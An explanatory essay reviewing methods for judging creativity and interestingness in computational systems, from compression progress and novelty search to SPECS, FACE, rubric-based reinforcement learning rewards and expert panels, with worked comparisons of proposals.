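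Compression progress corrects a fault in his earlier design. In 1990 he rewarded a program for its prediction errors, assuming it would improve wherever its errors were large. But the program can't improve at predicting noise, so it may keep watching noise and collecting rewards. In 1991 he began rewarding improvement in its predictions instead.

No general method can find the shortest description of a piece of data, so a practical system has to use a particular compressor, which has its own limits. The digits of pi look random to a compressor that only counts how often digits occur, although a short program can produce them all. Schmidhuber accepts that the result depends on the observer. He thinks this dependence explains why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schoenberg more than people who haven't. Lamb and colleagues describe a similar theory by the psychologist Paul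 Silvia, which holds that people take an interest in art that is new to them and that they don't yet understand, provided they think they could.

A bigger problem is that learnable patterns can be worthless. The repeated block scores 960 bits but is of no use to anyone. Schmidhuber separates this kind of interest from external rewards such as money or praise, so it was not meant to cover everything people value.

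The measure is also awkward to apply to a plan. Nobody can compress the results of the chess experiment until someone has run it, so an evaluator would have to predict how much anyone would learn from them, and the two experts already disagree about that.

### Novelty search and impressiveness

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses novelty search, a method that leaves the goal out of the search. Lehman and Stanley were worried about deception, in which rewarding progress towards a goal prevents a program from reaching it. Someone evolving a robot to escape a maze might keep the robots that finish closest to the exit, but if there is a dead end right beside the exit, the robots will collect there. Novelty search keeps the robots whose behaviour differs most from what earlier robots did. It scores each behaviour by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in a record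 of past behaviours, so going to the dead end scores low once several robots have been there.

Here too, the designer's choice of what to measure the distance between is important. If the program compares the robots' final positions, the robots spread out through the maze, but if it compares their wheel movements, they can keep finding new movements while staying in one place. A maze also has a limited number of places to go, whereas random strings of text are nearly all far apart, so a search for novel text could produce nonsense indefinitely.

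Lehman and Stanley later turned to impressiveness in *Beyond Open-Endedness* (2012). As Lamb and colleagues summarize it, a product is impressive if it is easy to appreciate but hard to recreate. The coin flips are extremely hard to recreate by chance, but nobody can see anything in them to appreciate. The repeated block is easy to appreciate once someone points it out, but it is also easy to recreate, so it gets no credit on this test, though it does under compression progress.

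A program can estimate how hard something is to recreate by attempting it. Appreciation is harder to automate, but there may be a shortcut in mathematics. A theorem with a short statement and a long proof is often easy to understand and hard to prove, and some recent systems use the ratio of the two lengths to pick out interesting theorems.

### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Douglas Lenat's 1977 program AM explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules. One rule was to examine the extreme cases of an interesting function. Applied to the function that counts a number's divisors, this rule leads to numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes.

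In 2000, Simon Colton and colleagues used a smaller set of numerical measures in their program HR. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt five of these measures and tested how well they guided a new program. The program started with a few basics such as addition, multiplication and divisibility, and had 60 seconds to invent definitions and conjectures. The researchers counted how many of its inventions appeared in a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems they had taken from a number theory textbook.

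| Measure | How to calculate it | Average number of textbook items found |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Share of known concepts with the same examples | 5.1 |
| Parsimony | 1 / number of inputs and outputs | 4.9 |
| Productivity | Share of known concepts built from this one | no separate score |
| Applicability | Share of tested cases that are examples | 5.7 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 / number of steps needed to construct it | 8.6 |
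| All five added together | Equal weights | 5.9 |
| Random choice | None | 4.4 |

Simplicity of construction was the most useful guide, and adding the other measures to it made the results worse. The novelty formula, as printed, gives the highest scores to concepts that share their examples with many others, which is the opposite of novelty. Its low result may therefore be poor evidence about novelty itself.

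Tsoukalas and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short Python programs that scored how interesting a concept was. They tested each program the same way and asked the model to improve on the best ones. After 64 rounds, the best programs found 22 to 24 items on average, depending on the version of the method. Starting from arithmetic, the system reached powers and prime numbers.

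This is a large improvement on HR's measures, but it relies on a reference answer again. An invention earned a point only if it was on the textbook list, so an important concept missing from the book would have scored the same as a useless one. A program that is good at finding known mathematics may also be good at finding new mathematics, but this test can't show that.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses mathematicians' own choices as its standard. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, list the main results at the top of each file. Some theorems also appear on lists such as "100 theorems", and some have names. Gangloff calculated features of each theorem, including the lengths of its statement, its proof and the chain of earlier results it rests on, then found the weights that best predicted which theorems people had singled out.

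For the main results, the ratio of proof length to statement length ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one in 69% of pairs from the same subfield. The ratio sometimes fails because a routine calculation can need a very long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. All the features together were right for 78% of pairs. An LLM judge that saw only the statement was right for 76%, and combining it with the features raised this to 81%. The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

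Counting how often later theorems used a result did not improve the predictions. This is encouraging for discovery programs, which must select results to keep before anyone has used them.

Gangloff also found less disagreement about taste than one might expect. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the signal for predicting the choices of people who marked main results, compiled lists or named theorems. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights did not help. But these people had similar training, and Gangloff calls their agreement intersubjective, not objective. Fame also affects their choices, since a well-known author's theorem is more likely to get a name.

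The features were much weaker at finer choices. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 chosen theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the original from among its variants 33% of the time, against 21% for random guessing. They were also poor at predicting which new definitions mathematicians would treat as important. Later use was a better guide for definitions, which AM and HR spent much of their time inventing.

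### Multiplying newness, value and surprise

Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, propose one formula for every field:

creativity = N^α × V^β × S^γ

N is newness, V is value and S is surprise, and the exponents set how much each matters in a particular field. Because the formula multiplies them, anything that completely lacks one of them scores zero. Yang and Tuzhilin do not count a keyboard with rearranged letters as creative, because it is new and might be useful but surprises nobody. It would score above zero if the formula added the three qualities instead.

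They tested the formula on chess moves from a database of 94,565 games. A move was new if it did not appear in any earlier game. Its surprise was its distance from the average of earlier moves played in the same position. Its value was its score from Stockfish, a chess engine that estimates who is winning. To find out which moves were creative, they collected experts' written comments and had three language models pick out the comments about creativity. This left 639 moves, 78% of which the experts had called creative.

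The simple version of the formula ranked a creative move above an uncreative one 62% of the time and a more flexible version did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and Tuzhilin call this satisfactory for such a difficult task and compare it with a medical model that scored 60% at predicting how well bladder treatments would work. The two tasks are too different for the comparison to help much.

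A painting's newness was its distance from the most similar earlier painting, its surprise was how improbable it was given earlier ones, and its value was its highest inflation-adjusted auction price. Three language models searched the web and commented on the creativity of works by Käthe Kollwitz, Pierre-Auguste Renoir and Pablo Picasso, and another model turned the comments into scores between 0 and 1. On 1,862 paintings, the formula's average error was 0.029.

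The language models had called most of the paintings creative, so the scores may have been close together. If they were, a formula that gave every painting the average score might have done just as well, and Yang and Tuzhilin report no such comparison. They also tried three ways of turning the pictures into numbers. Newness and surprise both depend on those numbers, yet the simple version's average error was 0.0287 every time, so newness and surprise probably contributed very little.

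For both chess and paintings, the formula's value term comes from a judgement made elsewhere, which the formula combines with other numbers. Stockfish can supply that judgement for chess because the game has an agreed aim and the engine is already very good at judging progress towards it. But its scores are positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is, so using them directly, as the paper describes, would penalize a strong move by Black unless someone reversed the sign. For paintings, the judgement comes from bidders, since Yang and Tuzhilin use the highest price ever paid. They chose this partly with van Gogh in mind, but someone applying the formula in 1890 would still have given his work almost no value. The chess-transcript proposal has no engine or auction to supply a value.

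The creativity score also depends more on the value term because they measure surprise as improbability. They rejected Bayesian surprise because one more painting hardly changes the beliefs of an observer who has already seen hundreds of thousands. Improbability doesn't shrink in this way, but it brings back the problem with noise. A canvas of random pixels would be both unlike every earlier painting and very improbable, so only a low price would keep its creativity score down.

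### Whose taste is in the formula?

A critic could object that all these calculations depend on somebody's taste. Someone has to choose the definition of order in Birkhoff's formula, the list of hypotheses in Bayesian surprise, and the way to measure distance in novelty search. Luo and colleagues similarly note that when programs judge photographs by features chosen in advance, the results depend on the designers' experience and their rules of composition. Learning from data doesn't remove this dependence. In a 2004 study they describe, the training labels recorded whether a professional or a home user had taken each photograph, not whether anyone found it beautiful.

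The objection is correct, and the examples support it. Schmidhuber comes closest to avoiding it because he lets the observer vary, but someone still has to choose the observer. Counting learning as valuable is also a matter of taste, as the repeated block shows.

The best defense of a formula that encodes someone's taste is that people can inspect it. One line of arithmetic is enough to show that dividing order by complexity can rank a row of zeros first. Tsoukalas and colleagues noticed that their best programs scored the concept of equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements, and they could look for the cause in the code. It is much harder to find out why a language model reversed its judgment of a research idea after a small change to the prompt.

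Inspecting a formula becomes less informative as the formula grows. Gangloff can say with confidence whether most features raise or lower a theorem's score, but not how much each one matters, because many features overlap.

Correcting a formula also requires evidence that the formula can't provide. Anyone can see that the painting formula uses auction prices and can replace them with critics' scores. To decide whether the new version is better, they would need other evidence about which paintings are good.

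## Scoring separate criteria and the process behind the work

Some of that evidence may lie in how the work was made. Ritchie left this out of his framework. Simon Colton, who built the mathematics program HR and a painting program called The Painting Fool, thinks leaving it out is right only for some fields. In *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), he accepts that people can enjoy a joke without knowing how anyone came up with it, and that scientists can often assess a hypothesis without knowing its origin. The process matters more for paintings. A watercolour that Photoshop simulates in seconds may look as good as one that took a trained artist several days, but viewers will probably value it less, because they credit the artist with effort and experience.

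Colton describes a vicious circle. People assume that computers aren't creative, so they have a low opinion of computers' pictures, and a program can't gain a reputation for creativity until people admire its pictures.

### The creative tripod

Colton's solution is the creative tripod, whose legs are skill, appreciation and imagination. He thinks we should be able to call a program creative if people can see all three in its behaviour and its products are valuable. He applies the test to AARON, a program that the artist Harold Cohen wrote to paint people and plants in rooms. Colton credits AARON with skill and some imagination, but after talking to Cohen, he thought it unlikely that the program had any appreciation of what it was doing, so people can still object that it can't really be creative.

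A program only has to appear to have these qualities. Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, observes that Colton judged two of his own programs this way and did not discuss who should decide in general. She also notes that programs can seem less creative once people know how they work, and that Colton's solution is to describe them only in high-level terms. Leaving out the details may be reasonable for an artist who wants a fair hearing, but it is a bad sign in a method for judging work, because learning more about the process should improve an evaluator's assessment, not just make it less flattering.

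Oliver Bown found terms like these too loose to test. Suppose a painting program scores each of its pictures and discards the worst half. If one evaluator calls this appreciation and another calls it sorting, no experiment could show who is right, because they agree about everything the program does. Because the terms are so loose, Ventura could also argue that RASTER, his imaginary program for producing near-copies of web pictures, has all three qualities. A testable version would name a behaviour, for example by asking whether people prefer the pictures the program kept to the ones it discarded.

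### FACE

In 2011 Colton, Charnley and Pease proposed a more concrete list, which records the kinds of thing that a program can generate. The letters of FACE stand for:

- **Framing:** information that puts the work in context, such as a commentary on it.
- **Aesthetic:** a measure for judging the work.
- **Concept:** the idea or procedure behind the work.
- **Expression:** a particular product of the concept, such as a tune.

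Each letter also takes a g or a p. A program that writes tunes gets Eg, and one that invents new methods of writing tunes gets Ep.

A companion model, IDEA, describes the effects of a creative act on an ideal audience, including changes in the audience's well-being and the effort needed to appreciate the work. It includes formulas for shock, popularity, divisiveness and several other effects. Jordanous points out that Pease and Colton assumed some of these effects were desirable without fully justifying the assumption.

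FACE is easier to test than the tripod. Anyone who can read a program's code can check whether it writes commentaries on its tunes. But a program gets the entry "Eg" whether its tunes are wonderful or terrible, and it gets credit for an aesthetic whether or not that aesthetic is any good.

### SPECS and its 14 components

Jordanous thought that no fixed list would suit every field. Her Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, or SPECS, has three steps:

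1. Say what creativity means, both in general and in the field where the program works.
2. Turn this definition into separate standards.
3. Test the program against each standard and report the results.

Evaluators may use any definition of creativity they can justify, including the tripod. Jordanous recommends one she derived by comparing sixty years of academic papers about creativity with papers on other subjects. She found 694 words that appeared unusually often in the creativity papers and sorted them into 14 themes, using clustering software and her own inspection.

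To apply the components to musical improvisation, she asked 34 people, most of them musicians, what creativity meant in that setting. She weighted each component by its share of their comments, after subtracting negative mentions from positive ones.

| Component | In brief | Weight in improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction and communication | Sharing work and responding to others | 14.9% |
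| Intention and emotional involvement | Wanting to do the task and investing feeling in it | 13.9% |
| Domain competence | Knowledge and skill in the field | 12.5% |
| Active involvement and persistence | Taking part and continuing through difficulties | 7.8% |
| Variety, divergence and experimentation | Trying many different ideas | 7.1% |
| Dealing with uncertainty | Coping with missing or ambiguous information | 6.4% |
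| Originality | Producing something new or unexpected | 5.8% |
| Spontaneity and subconscious processing | Reacting quickly without controlling every step | 5.4% |
| Independence and freedom | Working without being bound to existing solutions | 5.4% |
| Progression and development | Moving forward during the process | 5.4% |
| Thinking and evaluation | Weighing options and choosing well | 5.1% |
| Value | Making a contribution that others appreciate | 5.1% |
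| Generation of results | Producing something at the end | 3.7% |
| General intellect | General intelligence and flexibility | 1.4% |

The weights measure how often people mentioned something, which may not be how much they cared about it. A musician might never mention that a solo should sound good, because that seems too obvious. Participants also answered questions about words such as "originality" and "skills" before the questions about "creativity". Jordanous acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (2012), that this may have influenced the answers.

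### Three improvising programs

Jordanous used SPECS to compare programs that improvise music. GenJam plays jazz and builds its replies from what a human partner plays. Voyager plays in a freer style with 64 virtual musicians, regrouping some of them every five to seven seconds. GAmprovising, which Jordanous wrote herself, strings together random notes within limits that evolve in response to a listener's ratings. It uses Ritchie's criteria to turn those ratings into scores.

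The six judges were all improvisers who had also studied programming or worked as programmers. Each judge assessed two programs and had half an hour to learn about each one from recordings, a paper describing how it worked, and any available reviews and interviews. Jordanous then interviewed the judges, who gave each component a score from 0 to 10 and explained their reasons. She listed GAmprovising under an anagram of her name so that the judges would not know it was hers.

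GenJam came first with an average weighted score of 5.0 out of a possible 7.1, followed by Voyager with 3.3 and GAmprovising with 2.4. Only three judges rated each program, so the exact figures don't mean much. The judges' comments were more useful. For example, they praised Voyager's responses to other musicians but thought the regrouping every few seconds made it develop its music poorly.

The original study included a fourth program, Impro-Visor. Jordanous later discovered that a human musician had created its musical examples, with occasional advice from the program, and she retracted the results. The judges had given Impro-Visor the highest average score for value, slightly above GenJam's, but it came third overall with 2.5, just ahead of GAmprovising. A high score for value evidently added little to a program's total because value carried only 5.1% of the weight.

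The judges also understood some components differently. One wondered whether originality was the same as randomness. In a second study, which evaluated programs presented at a conference, one judge gave a poetry generator 2 out of 10 for social interaction and another gave it 8.

When Jordanous applied FACE to the three remaining programs, the one that had come last came first:

| Program | FACE entries | Rank under FACE | Rank under SPECS |
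|---|---|---|---|
| GAmprovising | Ag, Cg, Ep, Eg | 1 | 3 |
| GenJam | Ag, Cg, Eg | 2 | 1 |
| Voyager | Cg, Eg | 3 | 2 |

GAmprovising gets the extra Ep because it breeds new improvisers, each of which is a new method of producing solos. Voyager gets one letter fewer because Jordanous found no sign that it used an aesthetic measure to choose its responses. None of the programs explains its work, so none gets an F. Jordanous did this analysis alone, and she warns that her authorship of GAmprovising could have biased it. The result can be explained without bias, though, because FACE gives no credit for playing well with other people, which was the most important component under SPECS, and SPECS has no component for inventing new methods of generation.

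### Creativity and quality

Researchers who set out to measure creativity often measure quality instead. Jordanous surveyed 75 supposedly creative programs and found that developers had assessed the creativity of only 26. Another 32 had been assessed on quality or accuracy, 16 had no evaluation, and one had been assessed on what researchers learned from it. *Creativity vs quality* (Jordanous, 2018) describes a music program whose developers proposed a "creativity metric" that measured how closely its output resembled existing pieces, so a program could get an excellent score by copying them.

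Listeners have the same difficulty. When Jordanous asked people to rate the creativity of various programs, some admitted that they had instead rated how much they liked the results. One respondent kept doing this because they doubted that a computer could be creative at all.

She does not want to separate creativity from quality completely. Value is one of her 14 components, and she regards quality as necessary but not sufficient for creativity. Value also depends on purpose. The spoof research paper "Chicken Chicken Chicken: Chicken Chicken" has no scientific content, which makes it useless as science but effective as a joke about academic publishing.

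A good process also doesn't guarantee an output worth using. A program can score well on SPECS for social interaction, persistence and emotional involvement and still produce music that few people want to hear. A research system may consider hundreds of experiments, criticize them carefully and then recommend a bad one. Evidence about the process can help an evaluator predict a proposal's quality or find the cause of a mistake, but adding the process score to the proposal score would make the total hard to interpret.

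### Judging an evaluation method

SPECS and FACE can't both have the right order, if there is one. Jordanous tried to find out by asking 111 people about the programs' creativity, but their opinions varied too much to serve as a standard. In *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, Jordanous therefore proposed judging evaluation methods on five qualities:

- **Correctness:** how accurately and fully the findings describe the program's creativity.
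- **Usefulness:** how much they help someone understand or improve it.
- **Faithfulness:** how well the method captures creativity as opposed to something else.
- **Usability:** how easy the method is to apply.
- **Generality:** how many kinds of program it suits.

By correctness she does not mean agreement with popular opinion. The developers Biles (who created GenJam), George Lewis (who created Voyager) and Keller (who worked on Impro-Visor) assessed the methods for her. They saw the findings under anonymous labels and rated correctness and usefulness before learning how each method worked. Biles ranked SPECS first and Keller ranked it second, but they disagreed sharply about the tripod, which Biles ranked second and Keller last.

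Biles, who invented GenJam, called the FACE findings completely correct but was neutral about their usefulness. This makes sense, since an accurate list of what GenJam can generate may contain nothing new to him. SPECS produced much more advice but required more work from everyone involved.

Developers know their programs better than anyone, but they also have a stake in the results, and three of them are too few to support a firm conclusion. In her thesis, Jordanous also suggests that SPECS is more correct than FACE because FACE disagreed with all the other methods. This is weak evidence because the other methods relied largely on people's impressions, so they could all share the same mistake.

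Some stronger checks don't require a correct ranking. Evaluators can try a method on a case where nobody disputes the answer, as Ventura did with RASTER. They can change something irrelevant, such as the name of a program's author, and see whether the scores change. They can bring in new judges and see whether the results stay similar. They can also test whether the results are useful. The judges said that GAmprovising lacked any ability to evaluate its own music, so Jordanous could add one and ask new judges, who don't know which version is which, whether the music has improved. A method that fails these checks is unreliable. Passing them shows that a method measures something, though it may be the wrong thing.

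### Combining the scores

SPECS does not require a total, and Jordanous warns that one could mislead. But a funder still has to choose between proposals, and a list of scores for each one doesn't make the choice. Bhattacharjya (2016), in *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems*, borrows a solution from decision analysis, which represents a person's preferences as a function of several scores. The most common function is a weighted sum:

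v = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₘvₘ(xₘ)

Here x₁ is the score on the first criterion, v₁ converts that score into a value between 0 and 1, and λ₁ is the criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. A weighted average is the special case in which each value is proportional to its score.

Adding up scores for three or more criteria is valid only if the way a person trades some criteria against each other never depends on the scores for the rest. Bhattacharjya doubts that this holds for creative work, and gives the example of a study that rated cartoon captions for cleverness, humour and originality and added up the scores. A reader may happily give up some humour for more originality when a caption is clever, but may be unwilling to do so when it isn't, because humour may then be all the caption has.

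A sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. To prevent this, an evaluator can multiply, as Yang and Tuzhilin did in their creativity formula:

v = v₁(x₁) × v₂(x₂) × … × vₘ(xₘ)

Suppose a funder compares the chess proposal with a proposal to test whether language models make more mistakes when the moon is full. The moon proposal is new and easy to carry out properly, but almost nobody would have a use for the result. The scores below are invented. The weighted average gives 40% to novelty and 30% to each of the other two criteria.

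| | Novelty | Soundness | Usefulness | Weighted average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess proposal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| Moon proposal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.043 |

The moon proposal scores higher on the weighted average, and the chess proposal scores much higher on the product. The product seems right here, because a sound and original experiment isn't worth funding if it is useless.

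But multiplication gives the lowest score a large effect on the result, and that score may be wrong. If another judge gave the moon proposal 0.30 for usefulness, its product would rise to 0.257 and it would win again. Judges are especially likely to underestimate the usefulness of strange ideas, so a funder who multiplies scores should check the very low ones before rejecting anything. Averages still suit criteria that can make up for each other, such as clear writing and helpful diagrams.

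The rule for combining scores doesn't always affect the ranking. Bhattacharjya grouped Jordanous's 14 components under product, process, person and press, and rescored the three music programs. GenJam beat GAmprovising under all four headings, so any rule that rewards higher scores will put it ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the rule. A simple average of the four scores makes GenJam's result 1.8 times GAmprovising's, while multiplying them makes it ten times as high.

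In other cases, a careless average can lead to a worse choice. Bhattacharjya simulated a program that recommends the item with the best average to a user whose priorities the average doesn't match. When the mismatch was large enough, the user lost about 10% to 12% of the value the best item would have provided. He made up the users' preferences, though, and it is unclear how well real people could describe theirs in this form.

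### Rubrics as training signals

Developers now use lists of criteria to train language models as well as to assess them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended it to medical and scientific questions that need longer answers. Their method works as follows:

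1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the question.
3. An LLM judge scores each response using the rubric.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 scores and makes the better responses more likely in future.

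In one version, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, which a response earns by avoiding the pitfall. Checking an answer against a reference is the special case of a rubric with only one criterion. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

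The formula is a weighted average, so a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting others. One example from Gunjal and colleagues is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard dosing formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric's seven weights add up to 5.3. A response that used the formula, took account of the patient's test results, explained what they meant and then recommended all 780 units at once could still earn 2.0 points, or 38%. A response that recommended 150 units and explained the danger, but showed no calculation, would earn 2.6, or 49%, which is only 11 percentage points more than the risky recommendation.

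Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from the version with a single overall score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, which may favor a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

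A further experiment on HealthBench compared different sources of guidance for the judge:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

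The third row matters most when there is no reference answer. A rubric still helped a great deal there. In a similar experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%. But doctors largely know what a good answer to a medical question should contain, even when it isn't written down, while researchers don't have the same knowledge about a new research plan.

Later researchers have combined rubrics with answers that a computer can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one project in which the combination worked better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalize bad reasoning in mathematics. This is a good use of evidence about process, because an invalid step is a definite fault, and a model can make one and still reach the right answer.

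### What a rubric leaves out

Whoever writes a rubric in advance has to guess what responses will contain. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

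One of their science questions shows how a rubric can miss an error in the question itself. It asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and what role solubility constants and "immulcifiers" play. The rubric includes a warning against treating boric acid as an ionic compound, so its author had noticed one trap in the question. But immulcifiers don't exist, and the questioner presumably meant emulsifiers. The rubric repeats the mistake and gives points for explaining how immulcifiers work, but none for pointing out the error. Training on such a rubric could teach a model to go along with mistakes in a question, which is a separate problem from the general danger of over-optimising a learned score.

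Research proposals are even harder to score. A rubric might give points for a clear hypothesis, a control group, a review of earlier work and a realistic budget, and the moon proposal could satisfy all of these. If the chess experiment would also reveal a flaw in a popular test of whether models admit mistakes, that could be the best reason to fund it, but this benefit would earn no points unless someone had thought of it beforehand.

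Developers can revise a rubric as new kinds of response appear. One system cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) evolves its rubrics along with the model. Someone still has to decide whether each new criterion is an improvement. An evaluator could instead add points for "any other merit" to the rubric, but a judge would then have to recognize that merit without a criterion, as experts do when they rate work without a rubric.

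## Asking a panel of experts

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned rating without a rubric into a research method, the Consensual Assessment Technique. It defines a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in Jeffries, 2012, *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*). Appropriate observers are people who know the field. They don't have to explain, or even know, what makes a product such as a collage creative, as long as they agree on which ones are.

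A researcher who wants to use the technique follows these steps:

1. Give the same task to people with similar experience. If trained artists and beginners both made collages, the ratings might only show who had been to art school.
2. Recruit judges who know the field well enough to have formed their own standards.
3. Give them no criteria and ask for no reasons. A list of criteria would bring in the researcher's own theory of creativity and leave out any merit she hadn't thought of.
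4. Let the judges look at everything before they rate anything. Then have them rate the works against one another, each judge in a different random order, using the whole scale. Measured against Picasso, every child's collage would get the lowest mark, and the ratings would say nothing about which child did best.
5. Keep the judges apart. If one confident judge persuades the other nine, the researcher has ten copies of one opinion. Discussion can also correct mistakes, so this rule has a cost.
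6. Check how well the judges agree. If they agree well, average their ratings. If they don't, the assessment has failed.

Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, defend the reliance on experts on the grounds that editors, critics and prize committees already decide what counts as good work. Lamb and colleagues note, however, that those people usually talk to each other before deciding. Psychologists regard the technique highly, and Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, cite a description of it as the "gold standard" for assessing creativity.

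Research funders would find the first rule hard to follow, because proposals rarely answer the same question. John Baer and others relaxed it in 2004, when they found that judges also agreed well about stories and poems schoolchildren had written for different assignments.

### Poets and students

Panels often need ten or more experts, who are hard to find and may expect to be paid. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) tested whether students could replace the experts. The researchers collected science-fiction haiku from 205 college students, who had about ten minutes each to write one. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity on a scale from 1 to 6.

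Researchers usually measure a panel's agreement with coefficient alpha, which estimates how closely its average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size and kind. If there are k judges, and the ratings of any two of them have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kaufman and colleagues treat 0.7 as sufficient, 0.8 as good and 0.9 as excellent. By that standard the students did better than the poets, with an alpha of 0.94 against 0.83. But alpha rises with the number of judges, and there were far more students. Working backwards through the formula gives a different picture:

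| | Poets | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 10 | 106 |
| Alpha for the whole panel | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Implied correlation between two judges | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Alpha for a panel of ten | 0.83 | 0.58 |

(Kaufman and colleagues give the poets' last figure as 0.80, although the correction should have left it unchanged, since there were already ten of them.)

It would take about 37 students to match the alpha of ten poets, and they still wouldn't pick the same poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22, or about 0.24 after correcting for noise in both averages. Adding more students would therefore bring their average closer to that of another large group of students, but hardly any closer to the poets' average.

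The students also gave higher ratings than the poets, averaging 4.5 to the poets' 3.1, which Kaufman and colleagues attribute to the poets' higher standards. This comparison is unreliable. Judges were told to spread the poems roughly evenly over the scale, which would put every judge's average near 3.5. The published table also gives one poem an average student rating of 6.88, although the scale ends at 6. If the students simply used a longer scale, the correlation is unaffected.

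Students agree more closely with experts in some fields. On short stories, their ratings have correlated at 0.71 with those of experts. Kaufman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well among themselves and to a significant extent with experts. Different kinds of experts can also disagree with each other. When Amabile had three groups rate collages by 22 girls, the artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and 0.44 with those of psychologists.

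Experts sometimes disagree with one another. In *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, Hickey (2001) had music teachers, composers, theorists and two groups of children rate 11 pieces by fourth- and fifth-grade pupils. Kaufman and colleagues list this among the studies that found too little agreement among experts to compare them meaningfully with novices.

### What agreement proves

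A high alpha shows that the judges were all responding to something in the work, but it doesn't show what that was. Kaufman and colleagues warn that experts may misunderstand the instructions, apply unsuitable standards or have an agenda.

Suppose ten reviewers know little about how language models learn but all distrust research that involves games. They will all mark down the chess proposal. Their shared prejudice will raise alpha, and recruiting ten more reviewers with the same prejudice will raise alpha further.

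The poets' ratings seem more trustworthy than the students' because poets know more about poetry, but the ratings alone don't show which group to trust. Amabile defines creative work as work that experts agree is creative, so by that definition a panel that agrees can't be wrong. The definition is convenient for experiments, but it can't be used to find out whether the Paris critics of 1889 were mistaken about van Gogh.

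The right panel also depends on the purpose. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from ordinary filmgoers than from critics, and that science teachers may be better judges of a school science fair than Nobel laureates. Similarly, a funder who wants to know whether the chess experiment would help engineers should have engineers on the panel.

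### Guessing which one a machine made

The modified Turing test also uses human judges without giving them criteria. They see works by humans and by a program and try to tell which are which. If they can't, the program passes. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins proposed a version for music and found that listeners could pick out machine compositions that were too strange or too predictable.

In Alan Turing's original test, the judge could ask the machine anything. Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, think the modified test loses most of its power by leaving out this questioning. They would rather ask a painting program to "draw something warm", or to show its best picture and explain why it is good. The responses might show whether the program could do anything besides produce the pictures on display.

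They also object that the test treats human work as a single style, although people can often recognize a child's drawing and don't think less of it for that. They say the test hides the background to a work, such as why the artist made it, and encourages programmers to focus on superficial qualities. Worst of all, they say, it favours pastiche, since a program that imitates Mozart is more likely to pass than one that invents a new kind of music.

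Boden offered a looser version, in which a program passes if its work is indistinguishable from a human artist's or has equal aesthetic value. Pease and Colton reply that this tests cultural impact. One of Boden's examples was a computer-generated starfish that seemed to live inside a glass table and responded to visitors at London's Millennium Dome. Pease and Colton admired it but thought the creativity belonged to the three people who made it.

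These objections seem right, and they apply to research too. Passing for human work shows that a proposal is typical, but the moon proposal could pass too. A proposal that fails may have an odd style, or it may contain an idea that no human would have had, which is what the funder hopes for.

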